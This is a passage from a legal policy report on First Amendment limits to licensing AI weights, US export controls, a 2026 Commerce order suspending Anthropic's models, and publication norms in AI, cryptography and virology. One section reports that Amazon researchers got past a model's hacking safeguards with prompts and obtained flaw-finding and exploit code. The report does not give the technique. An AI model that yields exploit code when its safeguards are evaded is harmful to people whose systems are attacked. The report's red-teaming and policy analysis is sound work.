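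Others defend AI mainly by appealing to the rights of its users. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information from any source, including a chatbot. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers liable for any obscene book in their shops, because cautious sellers would then stock fewer books of every kind. Barthold infers that the government can't avoid readers' rights by pressuring the AI company instead. The argument concerns a model's outputs, so it protects weights only if people need the weights to get those outputs. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights could violate users' rights in that situation, but notes that most users reach models through the cloud.

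### Licensing with First Amendment safeguards

Congress could write a licensing law that would survive even if a court later decided that weights are speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the legal status of weights unclear and proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections anyway.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) is the classic statement of those protections. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because the censorship scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the court rules must be brief, and the ruling itself must come promptly. In court, the censor must prove that the law allows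 it to ban the film. Other cases require clear criteria, so that officials can't refuse a licence only because they dislike the applicant or the message.

Such a law might require a developer to give an agency the model and its test results before publishing the weights. The agency would have 30 days to show that the model has a capability listed in the statute, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. If it found none, or missed the deadline, the developer could publish. To block publication, the agency would have to bring its evidence to a judge, who would rule within weeks. The weights would stay private until the judge ruled.

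The Constitution may not require all of this. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in parks, the Supreme Court held that a licensing rule unrelated to content needs adequate standards and access to the courts, but not *Freedman*'s full procedure. A licensing rule based on a model's hacking ability would arguably fall under this easier test. The extra safeguards would then be optional, but they would help the rule survive if a court applied *Freedman* instead.

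An agency could struggle to meet a review deadline, because testers may need more than a few weeks to find out what a new model can do. Mark and Scher already worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI. The agency would also struggle to offer clear criteria if it kept the danger threshold secret. Developers would benefit greatly from a deadline, because competitors can overtake a model within months, and a review with no time limit may do as much damage as a refusal.

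### One licence rule, applied to four things

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring a licence to release any part of an AI system that finds software flaws.

A graduate student who wants to post the source code would have the best chance of defeating the rule. In the Sixth Circuit, the First Amendment covers source code automatically, and the government has to justify restricting it. In the Third Circuit, the student would have to show that the code communicates ideas, which should be easy if it accompanies a research paper. The rule also requires permission in advance and covers harmless programs as well as dangerous ones. A court would probably strike it down as applied to the student's code.

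For weights, the result depends more on how Congress words the rule. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights, and if they are right, the rule would probably survive. If Paradis is right, a rule requiring a licence for every language model would probably fail strict scrutiny, because it would cover thousands of models that endanger nobody. A rule limited to models that had shown a specific, severe capability might survive either way.

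A company that offers hosted access is running a service, which looks even less like speech than posting weights does. Mark and Scher nevertheless call restrictions on either one an administrative prior restraint, and think courts would allow both with proper procedures. On users' rights, Rozenshtein says that people can still use the model in the cloud. That answer can support a rule on weights alone, but it fails if the same law also closes the cloud service.

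The rule is least likely to survive when it covers outputs. A law requiring people to get a licence before a model could answer them would resemble the film censorship in *Freedman*, applied to every conversation. Lawyers disagree about why that would be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher would treat text that a person creates with a model as that person's protected speech, while Barthold relies on the reader's right to receive it. Alexander Tsesis argues, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech*, 2026), that machine text lacks the consciousness behind human speech and that this matters to whether the First Amendment covers it. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was unwilling to accept that a chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled. Even if outputs are speech, a narrower law could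 forbid some of them. Paradis, who favours strict scrutiny for weights, thinks courts would uphold a ban on AI systems that generate instructions for making illegal drugs.

### What the courts have not decided

No US appeals court appears to have ruled on whether model weights are speech, what level of scrutiny would apply to restrictions on them, or whether a licensing requirement for their release would need *Freedman*'s safeguards. The Supreme Court has not even decided when ordinary computer code is speech.

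In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to review its loss in New Jersey. Blackman and Flores (2026) argue for the company in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when a court should consider what code does. In the Sixth Circuit, what the code does affects only how strong a justification the government needs, while in the Third it can keep the First Amendment from applying at all. A developer of open-weight models would much prefer the Sixth Circuit's approach.

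New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the Court asked for a response in September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The justices have not said whether they will hear the case. If they do, they may still leave the status of weights unresolved, because the petition also raises a dispute over whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and the Court could decide that alone. Gun files are also easier than weights to defend as communication, because a designer can open one and see the shape of each part.

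## Export controls and the exemption for published information

US export law lets officials restrict technical information without going to a judge first. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending such information abroad or sharing it with a foreigner in the United States, and violations can bring heavy penalties. But the same rules exempt almost anything that its owner makes public, so a developer that publishes its work faces fewer restrictions than a rival that keeps similar work secret.

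### How export law reaches knowledge

The main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department has separate, stricter rules for weapons.

Both sets of rules cover knowledge as well as goods. In the Commerce rules, "technology" means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing it to Paris is an export, and so is showing it to a foreign citizen inside the United States. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export" because the law treats the information as sent to that person's home country. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an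 American who exports controlled biological information to Canada by sharing it with a Canadian in a Manhattan office. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign for this purpose.

Most exports under these regulations need no licence. Sensitive items are on the Commerce Control List, and whether a listed item needs a licence depends on its destination. An unlisted item can go almost anywhere without one, unless the exporter knows of a prohibited user or use. Most AI software is unlisted. Cremean describes the existing software controls as narrow and aimed at niche closed models. One of them, from January 2020, covers software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. An American company can therefore send most of its unpublished AI research to its London office without a licence.

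The Commerce Department can require a single company to get a licence for specific exports by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The department does not have to consult the public or publish the letter, and the requirement can take effect on delivery. In August 2022, it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, about six weeks before it issued a general rule.

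### What publication takes out of control

Under section 734.7 of the regulations, unclassified technology and software are "published", and so outside the controls, once the public can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further. Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. An author can also send an unpublished manuscript to foreign co-authors or journal editors if the aim is to publish it.

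Section 734.8 exempts fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The exemption covers results before they are published, so a professor can discuss last week's experiment with a foreign doctoral student. It no longer applies if the professor accepts limits on publication for commercial or security reasons, although a sponsor may check a draft for its own trade secrets.

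The policy behind this exemption dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s some officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities, and tried to keep foreign scientists away from certain conferences and laboratories. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities accounted for very little of the leakage, and that the country would gain more security from scientific progress than from secrecy. President Reagan adopted much of this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the government was to classify it. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, but any president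 could withdraw it.

Commerce can also narrow the exemption by amending its own regulations. Since 2020 it has kept control over files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, even after someone posts them online. It would probably need a similar amendment to control open model weights, and anyone who sued over it would raise the unsettled question of whether weights are speech.

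These exemptions do not cover confidential test results. If testers at an AI company find that a model can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen more infectious, the company may need a licence to show the results to a foreign specialist. Bloomfield and colleagues report that a licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish testing within weeks. The Commerce Department waives the licence for some biological information going to the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons, but the State Department's rules on military agents are much less flexible. A company that needs a licence can delay the model's release, leave foreigners out of the testing or risk breaking the law. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

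If the company posted the full results on its website instead, the Commerce rules would no longer restrict who read them. Few responsible developers would do that, so the burden falls mainly on those that share dangerous findings carefully. Commerce has been more accommodating about software flaws. Since 2022, its controls on hacking tools have exempted technology that people exchange to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

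Answers from a hosted model are harder to classify as published or unpublished. The service may be open to the public, but each answer goes to one user, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer does not count as published just because a public model produced it. The model may also combine public facts into something that no publication contains. The Law Reform Institute, a legal research group, put straightforward questions to models from four leading American developers. Every model gave information that the weapons rules would probably control in at least one category, though nobody tested the answers by building anything. The Just Security article concludes that the company running a closed model is probably the exporter. If so, developers may already be breaking export law when their models answer certain questions from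 foreign users about missiles or radar.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mostly with where advanced chips could go but also put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The new listing, 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced models. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computational operations, about five times a common estimate for GPT-4's training. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model above that threshold to customers in most of the world.

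Officials judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. The exemption also followed from the existing regulations, which leave published technology outside the controls. The result was odd from a security standpoint, because a developer would have needed permission to send its weights to one Brazilian bank but not to post them for the whole world. In practice, developers kept most such weights private for commercial reasons, so few had reason to use the gap.

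The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before its main obligations were due to begin. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls this a rescission. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it a policy of non-enforcement. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) likewise says the bureau does not currently enforce the 4E091 listing. Either way, the rule has no practical effect on developers.

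By August 2025 the White House was promoting open models. When OpenAI released two of them, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that America needed the best open models "for innovators to build on and for America to export" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Open weights thus stayed outside export control because two successive administrations wanted them to.

### The order of June 2026

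Ten months later the Trump administration used export law against two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that they share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending software.

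Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Reddie reports that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before the company could give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted. Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it announced the same day that it was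 switching both off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

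On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Commerce Department to ask which laws it had relied on and whether it had followed the notice process that Congress requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer sued five days later.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. Organisations named in an annex could use Mythos again without a licence, as could their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable stayed blocked. On the same day OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

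Commerce withdrew the order on 30 June, eighteen days after issuing it, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards), and staff and computing power for joint research.

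### Was access to the models an export?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter of 12 June. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

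Either ground supports the ban on customers only if access to a hosted model is an export. That is doubtful because the weights stay on the server. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies had relied widely on these opinions, and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website at the end of June.

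The Harvard essay also argues from the wording of the rules, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The rule also excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Commerce's best reply is that a foreign developer could train its own model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay answers that if sharing object code is not a controlled release just because someone could reconstruct the source code, giving access to a hosted model should not be one just because someone could distill it. Rozenshtein has raised another theory, under which an individual answer is controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item.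 That theory could cover an answer about missile guidance, but it fits Lutnick's letter poorly because the letter restricted two whole models and did not say which controlled items they would help anyone make.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, because so many people had access to Fable. That defence seems weak, because Anthropic's customers had only accounts, with no copy of the model to pass on.

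The order also covered far more people than the danger justified. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown calls this "without precedent", but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The government's case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers who handle the weights, because access to weights is probably a release.

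When officials identify an emerging technology for control, Section 4817 requires them to consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread abroad. Cremean, writing before the order, thought that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this was why agencies had imposed so few. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to controlled items. This suggests that the bureau did not already have that power.

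The customer that sued was Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that it filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asked a judge to vacate the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The emergency-powers law, which is the basis for most US sanctions, does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films, and Legion argued that this protects Fable too. That argument may not have helped it much, because Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such clause.

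No court appears to have ruled in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. The government withdrew the order a week after the complaint, so it can argue that the case is moot. Legion could answer that officials might issue another order and withdraw it before a judge could rule. Even in a live case, export decisions are hard to challenge because courts usually defer to the agencies, as Cremean notes, and Congress has exempted most of these decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging agency action. Commerce can therefore still try the same kind of letter on another developer.

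### The government's reasons and its critics

Officials who had just learned of a gap in Fable's safeguards could reasonably want access stopped until somebody had measured it. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A technique that completely removed Fable's safeguards would have given criminals and hostile governments the best hacking model then available.

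Anthropic says the gap was small. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so people with access to the Amazon report can repeat the tests. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing body, tested Fable's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is right, the order denied everyone Fable for more than two weeks because of capabilities that models already on the market had.

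The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, considered the export order arbitrary. It pointed out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary testing scheme, which President Trump had created ten days earlier in Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for spying on Americans, and a court had temporarily blocked that designation. EFF left open whether the export order was another punishment or a misguided security measure. The limited release of GPT-5.6 counts somewhat against punishment, since officials were also restraining Anthropic's main competitor, though by request rather than by order.

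EFF is less convincing when it argues that Mythos was not uniquely dangerous because others were closing the gap. The leading closed models were still far ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3 in the July tests on browser flaws, and a lead that large could be worth protecting for a few months.

The order also hurt defenders. EFF cites an open letter from cybersecurity experts and executives, who warned that the order kept security teams from using the best models to fix flaws before attackers could exploit them with models nearly as good. Axios reports that losing the models also set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. The harm was partly an accident of how Anthropic had to comply, but Commerce could have avoided much of it by exempting trusted partners on the first day instead of the fifteenth.

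Graylin and Rosenwasser also complain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that a ban on foreign nationals keeps most engineers at American AI companies from using their own companies' best models, because up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

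In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, likens the Anthropic dispute to earlier cases. He recalls that strict American controls on night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to find other suppliers and other countries to become suppliers. But he also rejects selling American technology everywhere, because some of it would inevitably reach China and Russia. He expected Anthropic to settle the dispute by improving its safeguards, but doubted that any such fix would be permanent.

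### What the order reached

The order showed that the US government can cut off hosted access to a frontier model within hours. Commerce did it with a letter to the company that ran the servers, and needed no new law, public rule or court ruling. Commerce's legal position was weak, but this made little difference because Anthropic complied at once and a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the order lasted.

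The order had no effect on knowledge that was already public. Researchers did not have to withdraw papers on finding software flaws with AI, and people who had downloaded open-weight models could still run them. Within days the Chinese company Z.ai released another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to 13 June, the day after the order, and describe it as a response. Z.ai cannot have trained the model overnight, so the order can have influenced only the timing and advertising of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser do not compare the model's hacking ability with Fable's, so the release is not evidence that foreigners had regained what they had lost under the order.

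As the release shows, customers might learn from such an order that a business can lose a hosted American model on a Friday evening but would keep a model whose weights it had downloaded. Competitors noticed this quickly. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and even the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to consider open-weight models. If enough customers follow that advice, future orders of this kind will affect fewer people, and developers will be able to monitor fewer users for misuse on their servers.

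### Controls after weights are public

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still be useful once weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chokepoints are places where officials can still withhold something a model's user needs.

Computing hardware is the most obvious target for controls, because the largest open models need many advanced chips and the Commerce Department already licenses the export of those chips. The department also restricts the help Americans may give others. Bloomfield and colleagues note that US citizens may not knowingly assist the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world without authorisation, even if they export nothing. A similar rule could stop an American engineer from adapting a public model for a foreign intelligence service. Officials might also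 try to control cloud companies that run open models for foreign customers, although the advisory opinions on remote access would make this harder. None of these measures would stop a small group from running a modest model on a computer it already owns.

Officials have more power before publication, while the weights are still subject to the export rules. An is-informed letter could then require a licence to send the weights to foreign recipients. It is uncertain whether the letter could also forbid the developer to post them online. The developer would argue that posting the weights publishes them and so exempts them from the rules, and that a ban on posting is a prior restraint. A US letter would also do little to stop Z.ai or Moonshot AI from publishing weights in China.

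In August 2026 an article in Tech Policy Press argued that safety reviews are pointless unless the government bans dangerous models that fail them, including open ones. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. The article compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison has some force, because a law can reduce harm without stopping everybody. But removing a file from one website doesn't reduce the supply the way confiscating a gun does, because people can still get the same file from any other copy.

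By September the dispute had shifted to Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, as Lawfare reported. If the Treasury used the emergency-powers law to ban Americans from downloading such models, the informational-materials argument against the ban would be stronger than Legion's, because a file that anyone may copy is more like a book than a customer account is.

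As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a general rule on open weights or hosted access. Mayer Brown had suggested that such a rule could set a technical threshold and place every model above it in a temporary category on the control list, so that all developers would know what worried the government. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open weights would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The Remote Access Security Act was pending at the end of June. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

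## Publication norms in AI research and voluntary restraint in other sciences

US law rarely lets officials stop researchers from publishing a paper, so what outsiders learn about AI depends largely on what researchers and their employers choose to publish. University researchers publish nearly everything, but the companies with the most capable models publish much less than they did a few years ago, mainly to protect their business. Governments have sometimes persuaded scientists in other fields to withhold work, and the experience of cryptographers and virologists gives some idea of how long such restraint lasts.

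### Why AI researchers publish

AI researchers usually post a paper online as a preprint before any journal or conference reviews it. Many also post their code so that others can rerun the experiment, and they report scores on benchmarks, which are shared tests for comparing methods. A preprint shows who had an idea first. Code and benchmark results help a method gain users and citations, which help its inventors get jobs and grants.

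Researchers have defended this custom against publishers too. In 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned over restricted access to its papers and backed a free journal instead. In 2018, more than 3,000 researchers pledged not to write, review or edit for a new subscription journal from the publisher of *Nature*.

Companies adopted the custom of open publication because they needed to recruit academics. According to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, large technology firms spent a decade attracting them with better pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, and OpenAI used it to build its GPT series.

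A government that tried to suppress AI papers would antagonise the researchers it relies on to advise it, test models and train its future staff. Many of them could easily find work in another country. Stanford and some other leading universities generally refuse research that requires secrecy, so a ministry that insists on secrecy may lose access to their scientists. Officials also read the papers, and if researchers stopped publishing, the government's own defenders would know less about what attackers could soon do.

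### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced a language model called GPT-2 that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI had trained four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, but released only the smallest, with 124 million. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media.

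OpenAI released the other versions in order of size, with the 355-million-parameter model in May, the 774-million-parameter model in August and the largest in November. In May it also released a collection of text from all four models that researchers could use to train detectors. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own account, says the nine months gave the company time to study the risks and everyone else time to adapt. Four universities and institutes studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. One of them, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, looked at how extremists might use it.

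Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and said he would publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 therefore kept such a model from the public only until people who disagreed with the decision built their own.

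OpenAI's staff also watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but with little technical understanding and hardly any explicit plans. The discussions had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted them, which would mean that withholding the model had drawn attention to it. As OpenAI acknowledged, this monitoring could not detect skilled criminals or governments, so it cannot show whether the delay prevented harm or the model was never very dangerous.

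A few other developers copied the approach. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator GROVER in steps. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI moved away from eventual release, offering GPT-3 in 2020 only as a hosted model. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

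### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

During the dispute over GPT-2, many AI researchers borrowed arguments from software security. In that field, someone who finds a flaw customarily reports it privately to the software's maker, allows time for a patch (often 90 days), and then publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this custom would work as well for AI, and identified several factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more.

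The effect of publishing a technique depends partly on what attackers and defenders would have known without the paper. If criminals already use the technique, the paper mostly informs their potential victims. If discovering it takes rare expertise or an expensive experiment, publication may give attackers knowledge they would otherwise lack. Shevlane and Dafoe consider sharing within each group as well as independent discovery, because attackers may pass a technique among themselves for years before defenders hear of it. Students' replications of GPT-2 suggest that a capable attacker could have built a similar model without OpenAI's files.

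Attackers must also be able to understand and use what they read. A spammer who cannot train a neural network gains little from a paper on training methods but a lot from a finished model with a simple interface. This is an argument for publishing some parts of a project and withholding others.

Publication can also bring more people to work on a defence. OpenAI's public collection of GPT-2 output did this by letting researchers work on detectors without having the largest model. The benefit is small if few people have the necessary skills, or if the affected organisations are already working on the problem.

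That effort helps only if an effective remedy exists. Programmers can usually correct a coding error, but they can't correct people's tendency to believe a familiar voice on the telephone. Software that detects cloned voices will miss some of them, and attackers can adjust their methods until it misses more.

Finally, the remedy has to reach everyone at risk. A browser can update itself overnight, but teaching every bank customer to distrust an urgent call from a relative could take years, and many would still be fooled.

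Shevlane and Dafoe are doubtful mostly because good remedies are lacking and hard to distribute. Much AI misuse exploits people and institutions rather than software, and in those cases no single manufacturer can receive a private report and fix the problem. They concluded that AI researchers should also study how other fields handle dangerous knowledge, and design rules that suit AI research.

With their analysis, an author knows which questions to ask but not how much weight to give each answer, so two careful people could still disagree about the same paper. The software custom suits AI that finds software flaws better than it suited AI that writes fake text, because each flaw is in software whose maker can receive the report. But if models find flaws faster than makers can fix them, 90 days may not give a maker enough time and may still leave its customers exposed for too long.

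### Cryptography: a review that authors could refuse

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-making and code-breaking service, had little competition from American academics. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The following year an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences on cryptography might violate the arms-export rules.

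The government soon found that it had little power to enforce this. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The same year, the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but withdrew the order after a public outcry.

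The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then turned to negotiation. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and others, including the NSA's chief lawyer. The agency would have preferred a law, but in February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, and the agency would explain its objections as far as secrecy allowed. If an author and the agency disagreed, an advisory committee would make a recommendation, which the author could ignore. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraints would damage research.

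Many cryptographers took part in the NSA's voluntary review of papers. Others declined, or sent the agency a copy only when they sent one to colleagues, so that the review could not delay them. The NSA objected to few papers, and public research on cryptography grew quickly through the 1980s. The review lasted because it required so little of authors. It probably protected few secrets, since the most important ideas were public before it began.

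In 1989 the NSA went further and asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle on fast methods of encryption. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties activist, who posted it online. Merkle presented the work at a conference the next year. As in the hydrogen bomb case, the restraint failed because of someone who had never agreed to it.

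In late 2026 AI companies voluntarily took secrets to the NSA. In November, amid rumours that AI had broken widely used encryption, 21 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on responsible disclosure (CircleID, *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that there was no public evidence of a practical break. Anthropic then gave the group and the US government an advance look at a theoretical result on lattices, the mathematics behind much of the newer encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published the result a few days before the government issued a wider warning, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

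That warning came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some encryption in current use but pose no immediate, widespread threat. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that they had reported these promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Their findings do not affect the government's post-quantum encryption standards.

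The NSA relied on the companies' cooperation, not a review scheme or a court order, to learn of these discoveries. The companies cannot guarantee that the details will stay private. If two developers found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and it might tell nobody. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, so waiting is also risky. A public warning lets organisations start replacing their encryption even if it omits the details.

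Google tried a more elaborate version of this after finding a way for a future quantum computer to break a common type of encryption with fewer resources. It published a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique for convincing others that a claim is true without revealing what makes it true. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, explains that the proof showed Google had the design while keeping the details private. Rivals still learn that such a design is possible, but defenders don't have to take Google's word that it exists.

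### Virology: the bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams submitted papers on how the H5N1 bird flu virus might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the manuscripts.

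In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, and the government passed the recommendation to the authors and journals as a request. US policy since the Reagan directive of 1985 had been to leave unclassified research unrestricted, and officials did not try to classify these papers.

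The researchers and journal editors reluctantly agreed to hold the papers back. The editors wanted the government to create a system for giving the full versions to scientists and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment, and the pause lasted about a year.

The government never built the sharing system. If the papers were restricted, they could have lost their exemption from export controls, and sending them to foreign specialists might then have required licences. Agencies might also have had to release their copies under freedom-of-information law. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and several people had seen the manuscripts. In February 2012 experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after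 a delay.

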